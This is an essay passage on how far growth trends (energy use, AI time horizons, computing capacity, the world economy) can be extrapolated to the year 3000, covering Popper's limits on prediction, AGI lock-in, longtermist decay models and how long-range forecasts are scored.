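| 2.9% | Rate needed for 3100 | 24 years | 3100 |
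| 3.2% | Rate needed for 3000 | 22 years | 3000 |
| 8.5% | Rate needed for 2400 | 8.5 years | 2400 |

The same historical record therefore supports any date from about 3370 to about 6400 for humanity's energy use to equal the Sun's whole output. At 2.3% growth a year, this would take about 1,350 years. Kardashev assumed 1% and, as Universe Today reports, got 3,200 years, counting from the lower energy use of the 1960s. Jiang and colleagues' date of 2371 for Type I, reported by Centauri Dreams, implies growth of about 1.8% a year, which would reach the Sun's whole output in about 3740 if it continued.

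Future Timeline's date is a little early by these standards, but its 2.9% annual growth isn't outlandish. In *Daily Life in the Year 3000*, the science fiction writer Robert Sawyer (2000) has the Sun enclosed by 3000, which requires 3.2% a year. Pelletier's timeline, which has the sphere finished in 2400, requires almost four times the past century's growth rate for nearly four centuries.

The target is also vague. In an essay on the scale, Nielsen asks which star a Type II civilisation is supposed to have, since a red dwarf and a red giant differ enormously in output. Again, the target matters less than the growth rate. Choosing a star a thousand times dimmer than the Sun would take only ten doublings off the total, or about 300 years at 2.3% a year.

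The arithmetic leaves out waste heat. Growing at 2.3% a year, human energy use would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 170,000 terawatts, in roughly 400 years. (Dyson expected this to take only 200 years, according to Universe Today, which would need growth of about 4.6% a year.) Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If they generated that much on the ground, for example by nuclear fusion, the planet would warm until it radiated the extra heat away. By the standard formula for radiating bodies, its average surface temperature would settle at about 85°C. Collecting sunlight that already reaches the Earth would largely avoid this warming, but it could supply at most 170,000 terawatts.

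So growth in energy use would have to stop or move into space by about 2425. The figures for 1800 to 2015 record people burning coal, oil and gas on a planet that had plenty of them. They don't show how quickly anyone can take asteroids apart and build solar collectors, which is what the trend would have to describe for most of its length.

The extrapolation breaks down completely at Type III. Gray calculated that, at 1% growth a year, humanity would command the energy of the galaxy in about 5,000 years, a date he called "almost certainly wrong" because parts of the galaxy are tens of thousands of light years away. Exponential growth at any constant rate eventually outpaces even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light. The civilisation's territory grows with the cube of the time elapsed, so ten times as long gives it a thousand times as much space.

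Future Timeline avoids the problem by putting Type III in the year 1,000,000. In its timeline, energy use would double about once every 30,000 years between 3100 and then, compared with once every 24 years before 3100. That span is much more believable than 5,000 years, but it means that growth in energy use almost stops once the Dyson sphere is built, and no entry mentions this slowdown.

### A trend that passes the age of the universe in 2039

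AI researchers have measured some much faster trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's task time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

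Extending the trend for a few years gives striking but intelligible results. The horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028, and a forty-year career in the spring of 2030. It would pass the age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, in the middle of 2039, because that is only 42 doublings from 27 hours. In the year 3000, the horizon in hours would be a number with 978 digits.

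Even if the doubling time lengthened to a full year, the horizon would pass the age of the universe in about 2069. Growth this fast must slow or stop long before 3000, probably within the lifetime of most people now alive.

METR's time-horizon trend could break even if AI progress doesn't slow. METR needs to know how long a skilled person takes to do each task, and no person can spend longer than a career on one. A model that could finish half of all tasks of any length would also have no finite time horizon, so the measured trend might rise sharply just before it became meaningless. We would therefore learn little from the end of this trend about how capable AI eventually gets.

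Growth in computing power has a more ordinary limit, because chips need factories and electricity. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents rose faster, by an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but Epoch AI (November 2026) expects that growth to slow as well.

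Chips become more efficient, so their power use grows more slowly than their output. Even so, in its ranking of data centres, Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. If the power of the largest data centre doubled only every two years, by about 2055 a single data centre would use as much energy as the whole world does today.

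### How a curve bends

Growth that approaches a limit often follows an S-curve, which starts out exponential, becomes roughly straight in the middle and flattens near the top. The standard version is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K), where r is the growth rate at the start, y is the present level and K is the ceiling. When y is tiny compared with K, the growth rate is almost exactly r, so growth is practically exponential. When y reaches half of K, the growth rate has fallen to half of r.

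Forecasters can learn almost nothing about the ceiling from the early part of the curve. When a quantity reaches 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 1%, far too little to notice in real data. By then it is fewer than seven doublings from the ceiling. If it kept doubling every nine months, it would get there in about five years, though slowing growth makes the wait a little longer.

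The drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth in AI chip sales might be the start of such a bend. It might equally be the end of an unusual rush in 2023, after which sales settled into steady exponential growth. Three years of figures fit both explanations.

### Kurzweil's chain of technologies

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but *The Singularity Is Near* argues that when one levels off, another replaces it and the larger trend continues. In computing he counts five successive technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each ran into limits, but the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept rising through all five. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits made from molecules.

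Kurzweil calls the general rule the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of technology to build the next one faster, and success attracts money, so the growth rate itself rises. He estimates that the pace of innovation doubles every decade. At the pace of the year 2000, all the progress of the 20th century would have taken about twenty years, and that of the 21st would take about 20,000.

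Kurzweil's best example is gene sequencing. In 1990 many biochemists thought that transcribing the human genome would take a century, because a year's work had just covered one ten-thousandth of it. But if the amount sequenced doubles each year, the whole genome is covered in the fourteenth year. The Human Genome Project announced in 2003 that it had finished. The sceptics knew the work far better than Kurzweil did, but they had extended the trend as a straight line.

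That success covered about thirteen doublings in a field where the method and the goal were both clear, whereas reaching the computer of 2220 would take 110. The trend has run through five technologies in a little over a century, or a new one roughly every 22 years. At that rate, it would have to survive about nine more changes of technology by 2220. If each change has a 95% chance of going smoothly, the chance that all nine do is about 63%, and 95% is a generous guess for technologies that nobody has invented yet.

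Computing is also a favourable example, since people noticed it because its trend lasted so long. Aircraft had a similar succession, from propellers to jets to the supersonic Concorde, but it stopped, and today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s. Faster aircraft were possible, but too few passengers would pay for them.

Medicine has also advanced more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that this would take five to ten years, but no such drug had arrived by 2013.

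Kurzweil's broader evidence is a set of charts running from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, on which the gaps between major events shrink steadily. He combined fifteen lists of events to show that the pattern didn't depend on his choices, and used a condensed version by the physicist Theodore Modis. Modis drew the opposite conclusion from this kind of data, and argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the growth would turn out to be an S-curve like other natural growth and that the pace of change would eventually fall.

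Kurzweil's law has a stopping point, which comes when machines are using the matter and energy in this part of the universe for computation about as well as physics allows. After that, he expects intelligence to grow only by spreading outwards, at the speed of light unless someone finds a way around that limit. If the pace of innovation instead kept doubling every decade until the year 3000, the millennium would contain about 2 × 10³¹ years of progress at the rate of 2000, and it is hard to say what that could mean. Kurzweil and his critics agree that growth will eventually slow, but disagree about how much progress will happen first.

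### Two ways to extend the world economy

Measuring the whole economy avoids the problem of picking a favourable technology, because the economy includes the failures too. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calculated what would happen if the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, which is modest by recent standards. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

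An economist might object that value can grow without using more atoms. One song or piece of software can be worth more than another without weighing more, and people in the future might enjoy things of enormous value that take up very little room. But Lloyd's limits suggest that matter can hold only so much information. His one-kilogram computer can store about 2 × 10³¹ bits in a litre, or roughly two million bits for each atom it started with. Gray estimates that a book contains about a million bits, so several world economies would have to fit into the amount of information in two books.

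Karnofsky's argument is less useful for the year 3000. By then 2% growth would have made the economy about 240 million times larger, and there are easily enough atoms for that. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would be some 30,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To sustain 2% growth, people would therefore have to move most of the economy into space or learn to produce far more with each unit of energy, which would be difficult but not impossible.

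If the world economy had always grown at 2% a year, everything produced in the year 1 would have been worth less than a tenth of a cent. Growth must have been far slower for most of history before it sped up. Karnofsky concludes that the present rate is a brief exception that will end in stagnation, collapse or further acceleration.

David Roodman, an economist also at Open Philanthropy, modelled the acceleration in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BC. In his model, growth gets faster as the economy gets larger. In a simplified case, output takes 40 years to double, then 20, then 10 and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years, so output becomes infinite by the end of that period. In the version that best fitted Roodman's data, the median date for output becoming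 infinite was 2047.

Roodman took the infinity in his model as a sign that something the model leaves out, such as natural resources, will become important before then. Steady growth at the recent rate would reach the limit set by the supply of atoms in about the year 10,200, while continuing the accelerating pattern of the past twelve thousand years would make output infinite in 2047.

Since about 1970, the world economy has grown more slowly than Roodman's curve implies. A common explanation is that a feedback loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. For most of history, more output had let more people survive, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Karnofsky argues that AI could restore the loop, because a growing economy can build more computers whether or not people want more children. If those computers could do research as well as people,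 growth might speed up again until it reached a physical limit.

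## What can be known about a date a thousand years away

Astronomy can reliably date some events in the year 3000, but growth trends cannot. A NASA catalogue by Fred Espenak and Jean Meeus lists all 11,898 solar eclipses from 2000 BC to AD 3000. Human activity will not change the dates of the future ones.

The places where eclipses will be visible are less certain. The Earth's rotation is slowing slightly and unevenly, so astronomers' predictions of how far the planet will have turned by 3000 could be off by about half an hour. That error would shift the predicted path of a total eclipse more than 800 kilometres east or west at the equator.

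Comets are even harder to predict. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Vaden Masrani, a critic of long-range forecasting, gives Halley's Comet as an example of successful prediction. The comet will return in mid-2061 and about twelve more times before 3000, but the error in its predicted return grows with each orbit because the planets pull on it and jets of gas from its surface push it.

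Physics can allow astronomers to be nearly certain that a star will explode while knowing very little about when. They expect Betelgeuse to explode within roughly the next 100,000 years. If every year in that period is equally likely, the chance of seeing the explosion before 3000 is about 1%.

Even a physical prediction can rest on a doubtful observation. In one of Future Timeline's two entries for the year 3000, the Pillars of Creation vanish from view because a shock wave destroyed them long ago. In 2015 a team using the Very Large Telescope in Chile measured how fast the pillars are evaporating and estimated that they would last about three million more years. If there was no shock wave, the pillars will still be visible in 3000.

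### Why eclipses are easier than revolutions

Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher then at Oxford, wrote in a seminar abstract, *Physical eschatology* (2020), that astronomers have the advantage of fairly simple systems, few disturbances and strong theories. The philosopher Karl Popper had earlier made the point more formally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*. Most scientific predictions are conditional, in the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Scientists can predict Y unconditionally only if they also know that the conditions for it hold and will go on holding. Over long periods, Popper argued, this works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Modern society does not fit that description, whereas the Solar System does, because empty space separates it from everything else and its motions repeat.

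People can also do little to change the orbits of bodies in the Solar System, though they have changed at least one. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour. The impact would have made any existing table of the moon's positions for the next thousand years wrong.

So astronomical predictions assume, without stating it, that nobody intervenes. Sandberg told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that close encounters between stars will dissolve the galaxy in about 10²⁰ years if nobody does anything, and that people would probably want to prevent it. Future Timeline names the day in 69,163 when Mercury and Venus will cross the face of the Sun together, but it also predicts that the Sun will by then have been inside a Dyson sphere for about 66,000 years.

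### Popper's argument

Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) argues against historicism, which he defined as the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which social scientists can predict its course. Marxism was his main target. In the preface, which Masrani quotes at length, Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

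In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a 2021 talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society about the study of large patterns over centuries or longer, Sandberg argued that Popper's critique "overshoots its goal". In his view, it rules out some kinds of prediction, but researchers can still study the distant future in ways that evidence could refute.

Knowledge clearly shapes history. In *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines someone in 1800 trying to predict or influence the long-run future without the theory of evolution or the idea of computing. Tarsney argues that we are probably missing ideas of the same importance. This matters even more for AI timelines, in which machines do the research and discoveries come faster.

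History may not always depend so much on new discoveries, however. In *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023), an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Sandberg described a disagreement between the philosopher Toby Ord and the late computer scientist Peter Eckersley. Ord thought that a civilisation would probably run out of fundamentally new technologies, while Eckersley thought that people could go on combining existing ones more or less endlessly. If Ord is right, and fundamentally new technologies run out before 3000, later history will depend much less on new discoveries. Sandberg himself thinks that we might be close to the end of technology or just at the start, and that nobody knows which.

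Popper thought the decisive step was that future knowledge cannot be predicted, and that logic alone could prove this. If we could work out today exactly what scientists will discover in 2500, we would have discovered it today. He extended this to machines, arguing that no predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, because it would have to finish the work before doing it. He credited Alan Turing with the proof technique. A superintelligent AI might foresee what human scientists were about to find, but it would face the same limit on its own discoveries.

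Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only because "future knowledge" is defined as what nobody knows yet. It doesn't follow that there will be any such knowledge, or that people today can't correctly guess what later scientists will accept. The objection works against the claim to a logical proof. It makes little practical difference to predictions about the year 3000, because the article accepts that unforeseen discoveries are likely, and a thousand years without one would be extraordinary.

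People can often foresee the outline of a discovery without its content. In the late 1930s, members of the British Interplanetary Society worked out how a rocket could take somebody to the Moon and back, about thirty years before Apollo 11. Their design used solid fuel, but they revised it after the war because German V-2 rockets had shown what liquid fuel could do. Although their original design was wrong, they were right that the journey was possible. They could not have worked out from their calculations that it would happen in 1969.

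Popper's argument doesn't rule out every statement about the future, and he didn't claim that it did. He wrote that it ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might influence them, and that economists could still test theories by predicting what would happen under given conditions.

Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued the same point using the example of climate change. The climate of 2100 depends on technologies that nobody has invented yet, but it would be absurd to conclude that governments can't plan for it. Daniel thought that predicting advanced AI was harder than predicting the climate but not a different kind of problem. Masrani replies that it is a different kind, because climate scientists use physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasters use trends such as Moore's law, and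 "trends stop".

Masrani is right about laws and trends, but the climate is a mixed case. Scientists can use physics to calculate how much warming follows from a given quantity of carbon dioxide. They can't calculate how much people will emit, which depends on politics and inventions, so they publish several emissions scenarios and calculate the result of each. These results, like the earlier calculation of how far waste heat would warm the Earth if energy use kept growing, are conditional predictions of the kind Popper allowed, not forecasts of what will happen in a particular year.

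Some scholars hope for more than this. The philosopher Nikolai Rozov argues in *An Apologia for Theoretical History* that Popper demanded too much of social science, and that researchers should look for stable groups of modest, local laws instead of one universal law. Peter Turchin helped found cliodynamics, which uses large datasets and mathematical models to find patterns in history. In *Why Societies Fall Apart*, the podcaster Walker confronts him with Popper's argument. The field's best-known prediction, which Turchin made in 2010, was of political instability around 2020, only ten years ahead.

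The historian Bret Devereaux is sceptical of theories like these, which assume that individual differences average out in a large population, as they do among the molecules of a gas. In *Fireside Friday* (2021), he argues that even two silver 2012 Honda Civics with the same mileage are not interchangeable, and that people are far less so. Even if the patterns are real, they come from societies of mortal humans who farmed or worked in industry, and AI timelines describe almost nobody like that in the year 3000.

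### Four broad outcomes

A less specific prediction is more likely to be true. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted all the possibilities into four. Humanity may go extinct. Civilisation may repeatedly collapse and recover. It may level off somewhere near its present state (a "plateau"). Or humanity may reach a posthuman condition, which requires at least one very large change, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or near-complete control by most people over what they see, hear and feel. By that last test, humanity in Future Timeline is probably posthuman by 2200, when the average citizen spends most of the time in virtual reality.

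Bostrom argues that the longer the period considered, the less likely humanity is to stay on a plateau or in a cycle of collapses, because either would require people to keep avoiding extinction without becoming posthuman. Extinction is permanent, so the chance that it has happened can only rise as the years pass. The chance that humanity has at some point become posthuman can also only rise, although a posthuman society could later fall back.

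The argument is sound within its limits, but it is much stronger for a million years than for a thousand, since a plateau that lasted until 3000 would be shorter than ancient Egypt's. The categories are also so broad that one of them is almost certain to be right. A prediction of "posthuman by 3000" would be correct for both a world of ordinary people who live to 510 and a galaxy full of thinking planets.

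Sandberg's remarks on collapse are relevant to the repeating cycle. He told Wiblin that past civilisations seem to have had something like a half-life, and that their risk of collapse didn't rise with age, as it should have if decadence had been building up. He concluded that civilisations probably fall through bad luck, and that the best protection is to have several of them, so that the others can rebuild if one falls. If he is right, we can't use the age of our own civilisation to predict when it will end.

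### What physics rules out

Physical limits can rule out some events by the year 3000, and the speed of light is the clearest example. A ship leaving now could be at most about 970 light years away by then, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. The region within reach contains perhaps ten million stars, around 0.01 per cent of the galaxy's total. Pelletier's timeline, in which humanity commands the energy of the galaxy by 3000, is therefore impossible unless faster-than-light travel is possible or another civilisation has already harnessed most of that energy.

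Few timeline entries fail so clearly, because Lloyd's limit on computing speed is about 110 doublings above a 2018 supercomputer, and almost any prediction about computers falls below it.

Researchers can also use physics to show what is possible. Sandberg calls this exploratory engineering, which means designing something that nobody can yet build, using only well-understood physics and adding a safety margin wherever there is doubt. The design ignores cost and may look ridiculous to future engineers. His examples include the Moon rocket of the 1930s and Eric Drexler's work on nanotechnology, which described tiny machines with diamond gears. Drexler chose diamond because it made the calculations easy, and did not claim that anybody would build the machines that way.

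Experts can be wrong about where the limits are. Sandberg recalls a 2008 workshop in Oxford on copying a human brain into a computer, where the neuroscientists calculated how much data a full scan would produce and declared that nobody could store it. All three computer scientists at the table objected loudly that the data could be compressed.

The bigger difficulty is that physics permits very different futures. Sandberg has described one in which humanity's descendants settle other galaxies and survive long after the stars have burned out, using energy from matter falling into black holes. He has also calculated that solar panels on part of the Sahara could power all of humanity running as software, indefinitely, so that civilisation would be "a little black square on a continent". Which of them happens depends on what people want, and he says that nobody knows what goals future people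 will have. He thinks the black square is slightly unlikely, because someone inside would eventually become curious about space.

### Institutions that do not change

The boldest argument that we can know something about the distant future is that AI might stop it from changing. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values or goals and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, far beyond the year 3000.

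The argument starts from the reasons institutions have changed in the past. Foreign powers invade them, their leaders age and die, new technologies or social conditions favour new values, and their own members rebel. AGI could deal with each of these. Digital records can last indefinitely if somebody keeps many copies and corrects the errors, so the founding goals need not become garbled. AI officials would not die, and they could carry out the goals without developing interests of their own. To settle a new question, the institution could in principle restart a copy of an AI from the founding date and ask it. An institution with overwhelming military and economic power would have no threatening rivals, and it could spread widely enough to survive natural disasters.

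The argument is about what is feasible, and it depends on demanding conditions. Somebody has to gain uncontested power, or all the powerful parties have to agree on a single arrangement, because remaining rivals would each have a reason to change whenever change brought an advantage. The AI officials also have to pursue exactly the goals they were given, even in situations the founders never imagined, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Sandberg's comments to Wiblin suggest another doubt. He considers a future that requires everybody to do the same thing "pretty unlikely", given how people are organised now, and calls systems that force them to do it terrifyingly dangerous.

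Karnofsky relied on lock-in for part of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists it among the weakest parts of the case and calls his own coverage "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, it had no detailed technical report behind it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote with two others, fills much of that gap. It explains carefully how lock-in could work, but does not demonstrate that it would.

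A society under a permanent institution, with no rivals and no new ideas able to change it, would be isolated, stationary and recurrent, which are the conditions Popper said forecasters lacked. Its future might be almost as predictable as an eclipse. But this would help only forecasters living after the lock-in, because nobody can say beforehand who will set the terms or what they will want. A writer in 2026 who is certain that some institution will fix the future by 2100 still can't describe the year 3000.

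### How quickly influence fades

Most of what people do now will not be that permanent. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses a simple model of how the effects of present actions fade to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very long-run future. The obvious objection is that nobody can predict those effects, and Tarsney asks how unpredictable they have to be for the objection to succeed.

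The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes his comparison of two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programmes in poorer countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would have a tiny chance of averting a catastrophe that ended or permanently crippled civilisation. Most of the research's value lies in the far future, so it depends on the research having a lasting effect.

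A later event can end an action's lasting effect if it would have put the world in the same state either way. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event. Suppose research prevents human extinction in 2050, but an unrelated disaster kills everybody in 2400. After 2400 the research makes no difference. The event can also be a good one. If humanity had died out in 2050 and another intelligent species had eventually built an equally good civilisation, the benefit of having saved humanity would end when that civilisation would have arisen.

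If such events occur at a constant yearly rate r, the probability that an effect survives for t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the half-life is 0.693 divided by r. The table uses this formula, with t counted from 2026.

| Yearly rate r | Half-life | Survives to 3000 | Survives to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 years | 0.006% | practically never |
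| 0.001 | 693 years | 38% | 0.03% |
| 0.0001 | 6,930 years | 91% | 45% |

Raising r from 0.0001 to 0.01 turns an effect that will probably still matter in 3000 into one that almost certainly won't. Nobody has measured r, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the events that matter most have never happened.

Uncertainty about r helps the longtermist's case, because the chances of survival should be averaged rather than the rates. Suppose somebody thinks that rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 are equally likely. An effect has a 0.006% chance of reaching the year 3000 at the first rate and a 91% chance at the second, which average to about 45%. Using the average rate of about 0.005 would give a chance of less than 1%. Nearly all of the 45% comes from the possibility that the world is very stable, and lock-in is one way it could become so.

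Tarsney then multiplies the survival probability by the value of civilisation at each date and adds up the results over all future time. If civilisation spreads through space, its value may grow fast enough to make up for the falling probability. He said in a talk on the paper that longtermism was mostly robust in the model. But he added that much of the expected value might come from very small probabilities of astronomically valuable outcomes, and that he still worried about how to respond to those.

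That result does not help the writer of a timeline. A one in a million chance of an enormous benefit can make an action worth taking, but a prediction with the same chance of being right is a bad prediction. Timelines also need many things to last at once. If an entry for 3000 depends on five independent features of today's world, each with a 0.001 chance of ending in any given year, the chance that all five survive is under 1%. By the same formula, if humanity has a 0.001 chance each year of leaving Bostrom's plateau, through extinction or transformation, there is a 38% chance that it will still be on it in 3000.

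### Humanity 3000

The Foundation for the Future, a non-profit organisation in Washington state, held the first of its Humanity 3000 seminars on the next thousand years in Seattle from 11 to 14 April 1999. The futurist Sohail Inayatullah describes the programme as a series of meetings of scientists, social scientists, palaeoanthropologists and futurists from around the world. They discussed whether humanity would survive, what would shape the long-term future, whether science would reduce ignorance or increase it, and what framework to use in thinking about such a long period.

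Inayatullah's *Humanity 3000* (2012), which began as a report to the foundation, compares methods for looking 500 to 1,000 years ahead but does not address what the next thousand years will contain. It covers Indian and feminist approaches as well as the usual technological forecasts, and it combines macrohistory with the study of how each period decides what counts as knowledge.

Inayatullah's main criticism of forecasters, in an earlier paper, *Epistemes and the Long Term Future* (2002), is that they often assume the framework of knowledge around the events they predict will stay the same. He calls this framework an episteme, a term he takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, and a forecast makes sense only within the episteme that produced it. He goes further than Popper, who worried about missing discoveries, by suggesting that the questions themselves may go out of date. A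 monk in 1026, asked about the next thousand years, would probably have wanted to know when the Last Judgement was coming, and could not have asked about AI, a term that dates from 1955. By 3000, asking how intelligent machines will be may seem as dated as the monk's question does now.

Inayatullah acknowledges that Western frameworks of knowledge still limit his review, despite its wider range. This is plausible, and impossible to correct for, since nobody can step outside the framework they think with. He also used no quantitative studies, so the review can help someone design a project on the year 3000 but doesn't measure how accurate any of the methods would be.

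## How long-range predictions are scored and how they have fared

Measuring a method's accuracy requires comparing its predictions with what happened. Most predictions about the distant future are too vague for this.

A prediction is easiest to judge when its wording is exact enough that people who otherwise disagree would agree on whether it came true. It needs a date, because a prediction that something will happen "one day" can never be proved wrong. It also needs a probability, since being wrong when 99% sure is a bigger mistake than being wrong when 55% sure. Judges need a baseline, a simple rule such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue", because a forecaster who can't beat the rule has added nothing to it. The forecaster should also have some incentive to be right, such as money or a reputation to lose.

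### The Brier score

The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event. The forecaster scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it doesn't.

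Suppose the same forecaster gives two events a 90% chance each and only one happens. The average score is 0.41. Someone who knew nothing about either event and gave each a 50% chance would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

The squaring also rewards honesty. If you think an event has a 70% chance and say so, you can expect an average score of 0.21. If you say 100% to sound more impressive, you can expect 0.30, which is worse.

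Over many forecasts, a low score requires good calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If it rains on 30% of days, somebody who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

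The Brier score separates good and bad forecasts of rare disasters only weakly. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. For such events Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, −ln(f), where f is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The same two forecasters would then score 4.6 and 2.3.

### Rewriting an entry for the year 3000

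In one of Future Timeline's entries for the year 3000, biological humans are seven feet tall. A version that somebody could judge might read: "In the year 3000, a survey of at least 10,000 men aged 25 to 45, all born with human bodies and still living in them, will find an average height of 2.13 metres or more. Probability: 3%." (The probability is only an illustration.)

This version can be compared with two baselines. Men born in 1996 average about 1.71 metres, roughly nine centimetres more than men born in 1896. Assuming no further change gives 1.71 metres for the year 3000, while extending the trend gives about 2.6 metres. The very tall people Future Timeline predicts would be shorter than the second baseline.

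The forecast has other problems that better wording can't fix. Unless medicine advances about as fast as the timelines predict, nobody who makes or reads the forecast today will learn the result, so nobody can win a bet on it or lose a reputation over it. Some institution would have to keep the record for 974 years, longer than the University of Oxford has existed. If people in 3000 design their children's bodies, they may also not agree on what "born with a human body" means, and there may be no such men to measure.

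We would also learn little about the forecaster from one result, because a 3% forecast is compatible with either outcome and testing calibration takes at least dozens of forecasts. The practical alternative is to forecast the average height in 2050. People can check that forecast, but it tests only the first 24 years of the prediction.

### Seven obstacles

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, investigated how forecasts made ten or more years ahead had fared. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises, and gave seven reasons.

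The first is vague wording. Muehlhauser gives some old forecasts that are precise enough to judge. In a 1980 forecast, the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, and in a 1972 forecast, carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Both were a little high, since the actual figures were about 6.1 billion and 370 parts per million. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is harder to judge. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it could beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when a computer beat the world champion. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet might fit, but the date depends on whether "wide"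 means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Second, even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 and over in the United States at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Over long periods, governments may also stop collecting the data needed to check a forecast.

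Forecasters also rarely state their confidence as a number. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the result is good if they were 50% sure of each and very poor if they were 90% sure. Words such as "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different probabilities.

The fourth problem is the lack of a baseline. Anyone can build a good record by making easy forecasts, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To tell whether a forecast was difficult, Muehlhauser would want to know what a poll of educated people, or a straight line through the past data, would have predicted at the time.

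The remaining three problems concern how people ran the exercises. Incentives were weak or unclear, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts. Very few studies make it possible to tell why one method did better than another, which would normally require assigning methods to forecasters at random. Finally, the old exercises may be too different from the forecasts that Open Philanthropy makes about its grants. This last problem is worse for long-run timelines, because nobody has ever scored a set of predictions about uploaded minds.

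### A famous list from 1967

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight judges with scientific backgrounds to rate each prediction independently from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). He counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), about 45% met that standard.

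The judges gave some of their best ratings to the predictions of cheap worldwide communication, perhaps by satellite, laser and "light pipes", and of widespread use of computers in business. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation lasting months or years and to nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive, and cites a shorter list in the same book as support. Kahn and Wiener called the 25 innovations on that list less likely, and rated them as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or chances of 17% to 83%. The innovations on the main list must then have had chances above 83%. If Kahn and Wiener had given each of those a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse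 than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

This may be a little unfair to them, since they also wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. There is also no baseline, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were. The innovations may therefore have been harder or easier to predict than they look now.

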